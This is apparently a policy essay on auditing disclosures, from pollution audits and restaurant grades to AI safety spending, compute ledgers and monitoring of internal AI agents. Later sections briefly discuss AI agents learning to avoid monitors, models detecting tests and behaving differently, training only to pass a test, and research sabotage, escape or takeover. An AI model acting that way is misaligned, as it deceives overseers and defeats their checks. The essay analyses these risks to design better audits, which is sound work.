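The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audits were unreliable.

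Prices were further evidence that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. An honest firm would have had to charge higher prices for reports its clients liked less.

### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. By random draw, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 came under a new one with four changes:

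1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
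4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the last rule, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to work better together than alone. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could go on inventing numbers. With back-checks but no random assignment, factories would still choose whom to hire, so auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient.

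### Fewer false reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 7% of these factories as over the limit, but 59% were over it in the back-checks. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

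Under the old system, auditors reported that 84.5% of readings across all the pollutants were within the limits, while back-checks found 55.7%, a gap of 28.8 percentage points. The new system reduced this gap by 23.4 points, or 81%, though some false reporting remained.

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the new system attracting better auditors can't explain the whole result. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system, which changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked.

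### Less pollution, but only at the dirtiest factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant either. The improvement came from factories far above the limits, probably because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where it found a factory polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% where the factory was at more than ten times the limit. An accurate report gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely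 to punish the violation it revealed.

The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline significant. They think the extreme readings were real, because the same factories had other bad results.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution had been falling under the new system but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus made auditors more candid. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

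### Auditors who depend on their clients

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. The conflict of interest they measured is therefore normal, though it may do more damage in some markets than in others. They cite a study of two credit rating agencies that assessed the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings diverged more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

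Many brands send private auditors to check whether suppliers follow their codes of conduct on working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when one of the auditors had been to the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

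Nobody repeated these inspections, so we don't know how many violations each team missed. A supplier that pays for its own audits may be better run, and a returning auditor may find less because the factory fixed what was wrong last time. But the result on who pays for the audit agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which doesn't have this weakness.

The finding on repeat visits is harder to act on because an auditor who knows a client well may become too friendly to report problems, while a new auditor may not know where to look. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors for longer than a year where a client's business takes time to learn, as in financial accounting.

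### Checking what companies report about themselves

Many disclosure rules involve no auditor. The Toxics Release Inventory, the public register behind much of the evidence on voluntary programmes in the chemical industry, relies on factories' own figures. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared those figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When factories reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops.

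They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of data, the share of numbers that start with the digit *d* is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, did not follow the expected pattern.

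Neither test proves that a particular factory lied. A monitor also picks up pollution from other sources, and a factory that estimates its emissions honestly may still round them in ways that distort the digits. The comparison shows why a regulator needs some measurement that the reporting companies don't control. It also slightly weakens the earlier studies of chemical companies, since a reported reduction may partly reflect a change in reporting.

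### Restaurant grades and the missing health effect

For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's letter grades for restaurant hygiene. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later, the county voted to require restaurants to display the grade from their latest inspection in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

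Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* estimated that grade cards in Los Angeles restaurants raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A brought in 5% more than those with a B. Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade hurt business, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness. These fell by 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner.

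Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in Los Angeles in 61% of the policy debates they identified. They had hoped to build on that finding with a randomised trial in the Seattle area, but found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied too much by chance to reveal even a 20% effect. That made them wonder why the effect had been so visible in Los Angeles.

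Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the series back to 1983 and added decades of reported illnesses. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which health officials linked to contaminated eggs, had struck Southern California just before the original data began. Illness was already falling from this peak when Los Angeles introduced the grades, including in neighbouring counties that did not change their grading. Between 1994 and 1999, salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in Orange County, which had no grades.

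Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those had introduced grades. They found a fall of roughly a quarter, about the same as in their repeat of the Los Angeles analysis.

The original statistical model was also flawed because it relied on the assumption that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The other digestive illnesses served as a second comparison, because restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect them. The table shows changes in hospital admissions after 1998 on a logarithmic scale, where −0.20 is a fall of about 18%.

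| Illness | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves an effect of about 0.01, or 0.02 using unrounded figures, which is close to zero. The original model instead replaces both trends in the comparison counties with a single average of −0.05. As a result, foodborne illness appears to have fallen by an extra 0.15 in Los Angeles and other digestive illness to have risen by an extra 0.14, so the model attributes to the grades a fall of 0.28 that did not happen.

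In their reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They confirmed that the decline in foodborne illness was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that adding just two earlier years of data removes the evidence of an effect. If the rule had influenced neighbouring counties, that would also have undermined the original study, because it compared places within Los Angeles that adopted the rule at different times.

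The critics are more convincing, because a benefit that spread from Los Angeles in 1998 can't explain a decline that had begun years earlier in counties without new grades. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so customers may well have responded as Jin and Leslie found. But without the hospital evidence, we again can't tell whether scores rose because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, which either explanation could account for. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems in how authorities designed and ran their grading systems.

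Evidence that customers use hygiene scores is stronger. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) studied what happened when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's restaurant inspection results. In a conference version of the paper, posting the scores reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%. Restaurants that got a warning were also less likely to get a second one. The same inspection result had more influence when people saw it while choosing where to eat.

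### Clinical trials and a fine that nobody expected

A 2007 US law requires the sponsor of a covered clinical trial to post its results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion. Doctors and patients need to see the results of failed trials as well as successful ones, because a treatment looks better than it is if sponsors publish only the good results.

Early compliance was poor. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that sponsors posted results on time for 13.4% of the trials likely to be covered by the law, and had posted results for 38.3% by September 2013. Companies did better than universities and government bodies, probably by more than this comparison shows, since a sample review suggested that 45% of the industry-funded trials didn't have to report.

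In 2017 the government clarified the rules for reporting clinical trial results and allowed fines of $10,000 a day (Steenhuysen). DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had reported 41% on time. Including late reports, they had reported 64%, leaving about 1,500 trials without results (InSight+, *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*). The on-time share stopped improving in July 2018.

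The 41% is higher than the earlier 13.4%, so clearer rules may have helped, although the two studies covered different sets of trials. DeVito and colleagues think compliance probably stayed low because enforcement was weak. A missing report is easy to detect because the trial is already on the register, and a sponsor one year late could owe $3.65 million. But if the authorities fined only one in a thousand such sponsors, the expected fine would be $3,650, which could well be less than the cost of preparing the report.

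DeVito and colleagues also set up a public website that tracks each sponsor's compliance. They could do this because sponsors register trials before the results are known. If they registered only trials they had already decided to publish, compliance would look perfect.

### Carbon emissions in British annual reports

In 2013, the United Kingdom began requiring companies listed on its main stock market to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared these companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe before and after the rule. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

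Downar and colleagues used emissions from industrial sites covered by the European Union's carbon market. This is an unusually good outcome measure because outside verifiers check the figures, so companies could not produce the reduction simply by changing their annual reports. Much of this information was already public for individual sites, but adding it up in a document that investors read may have put more pressure on managers than the raw data did.

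The estimate assumes that British emissions would otherwise have followed the European trend. Other British policies could make this assumption wrong, such as the minimum carbon price that the government introduced for power stations in the same year. An 8% reduction is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than if the companies required to report had been chosen at random.

### When disclosure changed conduct

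| Case | Measured outcome | Who could act on it | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Pollution levels | Regulator, which distrusted the audits | None in practice | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, new system | Pollution levels | Regulator, mostly against the worst cases | Random back-checks | Fewer false reports, less pollution |
| Restaurant grades | Inspection score | Customers | Illness records | Higher scores, health effect in doubt |
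| Clinical trials | Results posted on time | Regulator, which rarely acted | Public register | 41% on time |
| Toxic releases | Reported emissions | Public and regulators | Air monitors | Some reported drops not matched |
| UK carbon reporting | Verified emissions | Investors and public | Carbon market records | About 8% lower emissions |

A measurable outcome makes misconduct visible, but visibility alone did little in clinical trials, where anyone could see who was late in reporting results. Somebody also had to respond in a way the company would notice. In Gujarat, a regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and on Yelp, diners used the reviews to choose restaurants.

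Without back-checks, the old Gujarat audits would have looked like evidence of 84.5% compliance, and restaurant grades would still look like a proven health measure if no one had examined illness records from neighbouring counties. Companies and auditors respond to whatever number gets rewarded, so a disclosure rule needs a second, independent measurement that can reveal when that number no longer reflects what it is supposed to measure.

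The restaurant example also shows that it is much easier to prove that a rule changed a score than to prove that it prevented harm. When disclosure is voluntary, even the scores can be hard to see. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that in Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could decline to show their grades, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade.

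### What carries over to AI

The finding about payment probably applies best to AI. The conflict of interest in Gujarat was not specific to pollution, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. AI developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body would use it to hire and assign evaluators at a fixed fee. Evaluators would then not risk losing a client by writing a critical report.

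Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment. Most of those firms could do much the same job at any of several hundred factories. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and few organisations know how to test their models for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, which is a reason to assign it to the same company for several years, despite the risk that it becomes too familiar with that company.

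Having few companies also weakens random back-checks. Suppose a back-check always exposes a false result and each result has a 20% chance of being checked. An auditor who falsifies ten results gets caught with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

but one who falsifies a single result will probably escape. A factory auditor files hundreds of readings a year, whereas an AI company may release only three major models, and someone who misreported all three would still have about an even chance of getting away with it. It would make more sense to check every major release, which is affordable precisely because there are so few.

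AI models are easier to re-examine than factories in one respect, because a company can store an exact copy of a model and let a second team repeat the test on it. A factory's smoke and wastewater disperse, so a back-check ten days later measures something slightly different. But repeating the same test on the same copy wouldn't solve the problem of a model that detects the test and behaves differently during it. Gujarat's factories had a similar opportunity, because they knew when the auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day.

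The register used for clinical trials would be fairly easy to copy for AI. If developers had to register a model or a planned safety test before they knew the results, outsiders could see which reports were missing. At present, a company can run ten tests and describe only seven in its system card, and readers can't tell that three were left out.

The evidence behind an AI audit would often have to stay secret. A restaurant can post its whole inspection report in the window, but an AI company can't publish the details of a test that shows how its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Readers would see the auditor's conclusion but couldn't check the reasoning, so they would have to rely more on the auditor's independence than in an industry where outsiders can repeat the measurement.

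It is also less clear who would act on the results. Diners avoid dirty restaurants to protect their own health, but an AI company's customers would bear only a small part of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic, so they have less reason to leave a company with weak safeguards. Regulators, insurers and large buyers may have to put pressure on AI companies, as customers did on restaurants.

The worst AI harms are too rare for the kind of test that Ho and colleagues applied to restaurant grades. Los Angeles County averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, and even there chance variation made it hard to detect a change. The number of AI catastrophes may stay at zero until it is too late to learn from it. If five companies each had a 14% yearly risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five went four years without one, so such a record can't rule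 out even a very high risk. Auditors will have to measure things that come before the harm, such as how often safeguards fail under attack, and hope that these track the danger better than inspection scores tracked food poisoning.

They would also have to agree on what to count. The Gujarat bonus was based on the difference between an auditor's reading and a back-check of the same pollutant at the same outlet, and a legal limit defined how much was too much. Safety has no such unit, so two careful evaluators could run different tests on the same model, reach different conclusions and both be right about what they measured. Individual tests do produce numbers, such as the dishonesty rate that xAI uses. A second test that the company had not seen in advance would work like a back-check and help to show whether the model had improved or had only been trained to pass the first test.

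## Which measurements of safety work could be audited?

An auditor could back-check figures on AI safety work, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, but only if the measurement has a fixed definition, so that the company and the auditor count the same things. The company must also keep a complete record, because the auditor can't sample missing entries, and the auditor must choose which entries to examine. The published figure needs a margin of error, because without one readers can't tell whether a rise from 6% to 7% reflects a real change.

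OpenAI's 20% pledge had no fixed definition. Anthropic's 6% is closer to being auditable because Anthropic has a rule for work that serves both safety and capability. But Anthropic chose which week to measure. It also called the figure conservative, which indicates the likely direction of the error but not its size.

An auditor with access to a company's records still needs a clear definition of what to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Audits could reasonably start with chip-hours, which are easier to measure than the speed of research.

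### The compute ledger

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who work with the research group AI Futures Project, propose that AI companies keep a ledger of all their compute and publish totals from it. Their plan is to deliberately slow the development of more capable AI by having companies move compute from capability research to other uses. The ledger would let companies prove they had done so, and it could also show how much compute goes to safety.

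The company first builds a database with an entry for every job run on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, chip type and time window, plus details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What else the company logs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Named owner | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
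| Serving customers | Account key or login | Model, amount of text processed, transcript, whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Account key | The same, plus links to any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Named owner | Model, amount of text, transcript, link to the work it monitors |

The links are important because AI agents now start jobs themselves. If an agent on a project labelled "safety" launches a large training run, an auditor can follow the link and ask what the run was for. Some transcripts will be missing because the company has agreed not to keep any text from some customers. An auditor could see how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for.

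The company then has to add up hours on different chips, although an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose safety researchers use 100 of a company's 1,000 chip-hours, all on H100s, and everyone else uses chips that are 2.5 times as fast. Safety's share is 10% of the raw hours, but after weighting it is only

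100 / (100 + 900 × 2.5) ≈ 4.3%

Companies would publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could redo the calculation with different ones.

Next, the company has AI and human reviewers classify each job as capabilities work or not. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running models internally to support either. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare chips and new racks it hasn't started using.

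Finally, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Publishing regularly would stop it from choosing a flattering week. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but the company trains on the results, so Dean and Larsen add it to the capabilities share, which becomes 66%.

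Along with the totals, the company would publish its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a number of projects that it had labelled as non-capabilities work, say 30, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute under that label really went to capabilities, the chance that at least one such project appears among the 30 is

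1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only a fiftieth of it did, the chance would fall to about 45%. In both cases, someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

Even a complete ledger can produce several safety shares. In Dean and Larsen's example, other research is 4% of all compute but 6% of research compute (4 out of 68), and adding the misuse classifiers raises the share of all compute to 8%. Some of the other research may not be about safety, because the ledger is meant to measure capabilities work and only separates it from everything else. To report a safety share, the company would have to subdivide the rest.

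### What a sample can settle

Suppose that 6% of a company's compute goes to work that serves only safety, 10% to work that serves both safety and capability, and 84% to everything else. An auditor wants to check the company's figure without reviewing every job, so she picks 400 chip-hours at random and looks up the job that each one belonged to. A training run that used a tenth of the compute would come up about 40 times. If she sampled from a plain list of jobs instead, she would draw mostly tiny jobs and few or none of the large ones that use most of the chips.

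If the company's figures are correct, she should find about 24 draws that serve only safety. The 95% margin of error around that 6% is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points either way. She could therefore tell 6% from 12% quite easily, but not 6% from 7%.

The rule for the mixed work makes a much bigger difference.

| Share of the mixed work counted as safety | Safety share | 95% range with 400 draws |
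|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 3.7% to 8.3% |
| Half | 11% | 8.4% to 13.6% |
| All | 16% | 12.4% to 19.6% |

With 1,600 draws, the margin for the first row would shrink to about 1.2 points, but the first and last rows would still be 10 points apart. A larger sample can't close this gap, because a company that reports 16% and a critic who reports 6% may agree about every job in the ledger and differ only in how they count mixed work. The company could publish mixed work as a separate category and let readers apply their own rule. People would still disagree about which jobs belong in that category, but they could no longer mistake a difference in counting rules for a difference in effort.

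Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, so a project that mainly served safety but also made models slightly more capable could count as safety. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, it would count as capabilities. Anthropic's safety share would therefore probably be lower under their rule for the same work. Their definition is also somewhat ambiguous, because they elsewhere describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, rather than none.

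Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain why people who want to slow AI development favour a strict definition that companies can't escape by renaming or adjusting their projects, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. These people would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

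These choices suit a limit on capabilities research better than a measurement of safety work, some of which uses little compute. Westover and Sheffield also suggest that if experts find their definition too hard to apply, it could drop the exception for narrow safety work and count that work as capabilities. That would make a limit easier to enforce, but it would remove the separate figure for safety work that someone checking a safety pledge needs.

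Classification errors can also distort a small share badly. Suppose safety's true share is 6%, and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of safety compute but mistakes 3% of the other compute for safety. The company would then report

0.90 × 6% + 0.03 × 94% ≈ 8.2%

The classifier labels almost 97% of the compute correctly, yet the reported share is more than a third too high. The auditor can correct for this by having people reclassify a random sample of the jobs. This is especially important if the classifier is one of the company's own models. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges a similar risk in using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

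### How a company could mislead the ledger's auditors

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor has to check both that the compute she can see is used as the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute she can't see. Sampling jobs from the ledger helps only with the first check, because a job that was never entered there can't be sampled.

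Dean and Larsen single out misclassified capabilities work and the use of external compute as attacks that could happen without anyone lying. A research team that wants more chips has a reason to stress the safety benefits of its project, and enough small decisions of this kind make the totals misleading. Lifland describes how research could go unrecorded in a company's internal ledger. A model that the company offers to customers might do research that someone then brings back into the company, or the company's researchers might use a competitor's model. To discourage this, Dean and Larsen want companies to state in each disclosure that they are doing neither.

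They also accept that executives might deceive the auditor, or that employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They still expect a disclosure requirement to help, because a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false statement would check the figures themselves first. This seems plausible for misclassification, which managers can find by looking, but it is less reassuring if the managers want the figures to be wrong.

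Auditors could partly check whether a company has hidden chips by comparing its reports with outside estimates of its total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the largest developers use for research, training and serving customers. If such an estimate were accurate to within 30%, auditors could use it to detect that a company had left out half of its chips, but not a tenth.

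The auditor and the company also need to agree on which chips to count in the total. Epoch AI notes that developers may not control the chips on which cloud partners run their models, and so may not be able to move that capacity to research. Including it would lower the safety share by adding compute that the company could not have given to safety. Excluding it would give the company a reason to move work onto the partners' chips.

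Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is an estimate rather than a trial result, and it can hold only if companies adopt the measures and the measures limit hidden compute. Dean and Larsen are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

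How much a 6% error matters depends on the size of the number being checked. Suppose it means 6 percentage points of a company's total compute. Dean and Larsen discuss a 15% cap on capabilities work, and a company that claimed to meet it might be using 21%. That would be a serious violation, but still far below the 66% in their example without a cap. A company that claimed to use 4% for safety research might be using anything from nothing to 10%. The same ledger could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a large cut in capabilities work but nearly useless for checking a small safety share.

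A ledger of chip-hours also doesn't record improvements in how efficiently researchers use them. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, argues that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from such improvements. If capabilities researchers learned to do twice as much with each chip-hour and safety researchers didn't, the balance would shift sharply toward capabilities while the published shares of chip-hours stayed the same.

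### Monitoring AI agents

Anthropic's September 2026 proposals include measures of how well a company oversees the AI agents it uses internally. They cover how much agent activity the company monitors, how long reviews take and how often the monitoring system flags something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These figures measure safety more directly than a budget does because they describe a safeguard in operation. Computers also log every action and its time, so the company already has much of the record an auditor would need.

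Measurements of monitoring depend heavily on how monitoring is defined, as Anthropic's figures show. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the monitor that screens every action, usually within seconds, analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A slower system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. About 50 of those cases go to people.

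Business Today reports that one to two transcripts per thousand are flagged, so the slower system must be checking between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore review roughly one in every one or two million. The system monitors all actions, but people review almost none of them. That may be sensible, since nobody could read 50 million transcripts, but a company could truthfully report that it monitors 100% of actions even if its monitor caught nothing.

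The rate of blocked actions doesn't show how good a monitor is, because it could fall if the agents behaved better, if they learned to avoid detection, or if somebody made the monitor less sensitive to stop it interrupting work. An auditor could find out more by planting harmful actions in the agents' activity without telling the monitoring team. If the monitor caught 90 of 100, its true catch rate for actions like these would probably lie between about 83% and 94%. The result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the auditor had thought of.

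A company can easily inflate its monitoring coverage by leaving agents out of the count. Anthropic reported 30,000 agents working on its most-used internal platform, so an auditor would also want to know how many agents run elsewhere and who monitors them. She could compare the monitor's log with a compute ledger to find agents that used chips but don't appear in the log.

Review delays also need a careful definition. Suppose people review 999 alerts after three minutes each and one after 30 hours. The average delay is 4.8 minutes and the median is three, but the alert that waited 30 hours might have been the important one. A company should therefore publish its longest delays, or the share of serious alerts that waited more than an hour. It could still shorten its delays by raising the threshold for an alert, since reviewers would then have fewer alerts to check.

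A reported response time also depends on whether the measurement ends when human review starts or when the agent is stopped, since the agent may keep acting in between. An auditor could ask for the times of the harmful action, the alert, the start of human review and the removal of the agent's access. With all four times, a reader could tell whether a delay came from the monitor or the human reviewer.

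### Staff time

Measuring hours worked would capture safety research that uses little compute. An auditor could start from payroll records, which companies must keep accurately for tax purposes, and count full-time equivalents. Five people who each spend one day a week on safety would then count as one person.

Payroll records show who works for a company but not how they spend their time. Timesheets could show this, but employees often complete them from memory, and a manager who needs to report a higher share of safety work can ask them to be generous when counting safety hours. Mint reports that Anthropic measured how much of its research AI performs by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. An auditor could use the same kind of record to check a random sample of staff hours. But once employees know that their messages are used this way, they may start describing ordinary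 product testing as safety work.

Staff time also becomes less informative as AI does more of the work, because a safety researcher who directs a hundred agents counts the same as one who works alone. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own measure, so staff hours already excluded a good deal of the company's work. Auditors would need to look at staff time and compute together, and they would still have no obvious way to combine the two into a single total.

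### Dates of tests and repairs

The number of days between a model's final safety tests and its release shows whether a company had time to act on the results. Dates are easier to check than classifications because outside testers keep their own records and release dates are public.

It is hard to decide which tests and which release to count. Suppose a company begins using a model internally on 20 February, finishes its tests on 1 March and releases the model to the public on 15 March. The tests ended 14 days before the public release but nine days after internal use began. If the main danger is misuse by customers, the 14 days matter more. If the main danger is that the model sabotages research or escapes, the company tested it too late. OpenAI disclosed a case of such late testing, in which outside testing ended only after broad internal use. A measure based only on public releases would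 miss this.

A longer gap between the final tests and release isn't always better, because the company may keep training the model after the tests and release a version that behaves differently from the one tested. A company could also lengthen the gap by calling its last round of tests a "routine check", so that an earlier round counts as the final one. To prevent this, an auditor could have the company store a digital fingerprint of each tested version, which changes if anyone alters the model, and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. She could then report both the gap and whether the company had tested the model it released.

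The time from a reported fault to its repair shows how quickly a company responds to problems, and can reveal neglect that a budget would not. Measuring it requires a register of every reported fault, including those the company dismisses. Some of this information is starting to appear. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni) reports that OpenAI promised in September to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and released six at once. But repair times calculated from such reports would cover only the incidents the company chose to report.

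A company's average repair time can be misleading if it leaves out faults that are still open. Suppose a company repairs nine faults in five days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days. Its average is five days if it counts only completed repairs, and 24.5 days if it counts the open fault at its current age. Under the first method, the company keeps its average low by never finishing the hardest repair. It could also lower its average by closing reports without fixing anything, or by adding many trivial faults that it can repair in an hour.

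Outsiders can test for themselves whether a company has fixed a jailbreak. An auditor could report a working jailbreak, note the time, and try it again every day until it fails. She should also try variations, because a company can block one exact wording in minutes without fixing the underlying weakness. Outsiders can't independently test faults inside the company, such as a gap in the monitoring of its agents, so the auditor would need to see the repair.

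### Why spending doesn't show that a model is safe

Compute and staff time measure effort rather than results. Suppose one company uses 16% of its compute for safety and attackers get past its safeguards in five of every 100 attempts, while another uses 6% and attackers succeed in one of every 100. The second company has better safeguards despite the smaller share of compute. The first may have chosen a poor method, or its models may be more capable and therefore harder to protect. An audit of compute and staff time would not reveal either cause.

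Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the year to set up more durable rules. A company could fully comply with the cap and still release a dangerous model.

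Developers are closer to a shared output measure for capability than for safety. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies compare their models by how well they predict the next piece of text in material they haven't trained on. Lower scores are better, and on OpenAI's main test set they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and have since dropped below 0.8. An auditor with access to a model could repeat the calculation on text she chose. Mowshowitz objects that the measure doesn't capture later stages of training, and that companies divide text into pieces differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Even a perfect score would measure only a model's capability, and a more capable model may need stronger safeguards.

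Spending is still worth auditing, because companies have made promises about it that can't be checked by testing a model, and because a budget shows what they give up for safety before anything goes wrong. To show whether the spending achieved anything, an auditor would also need to report a result, such as how long a skilled team takes to find a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find one for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a company doubled its spending on safeguards and a comparable team still needed only ten hours a year later, either the extra work had failed or attackers had improved just as quickly. Either way, customers would be no better protected.

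## How could an outsider check that a company followed its framework?

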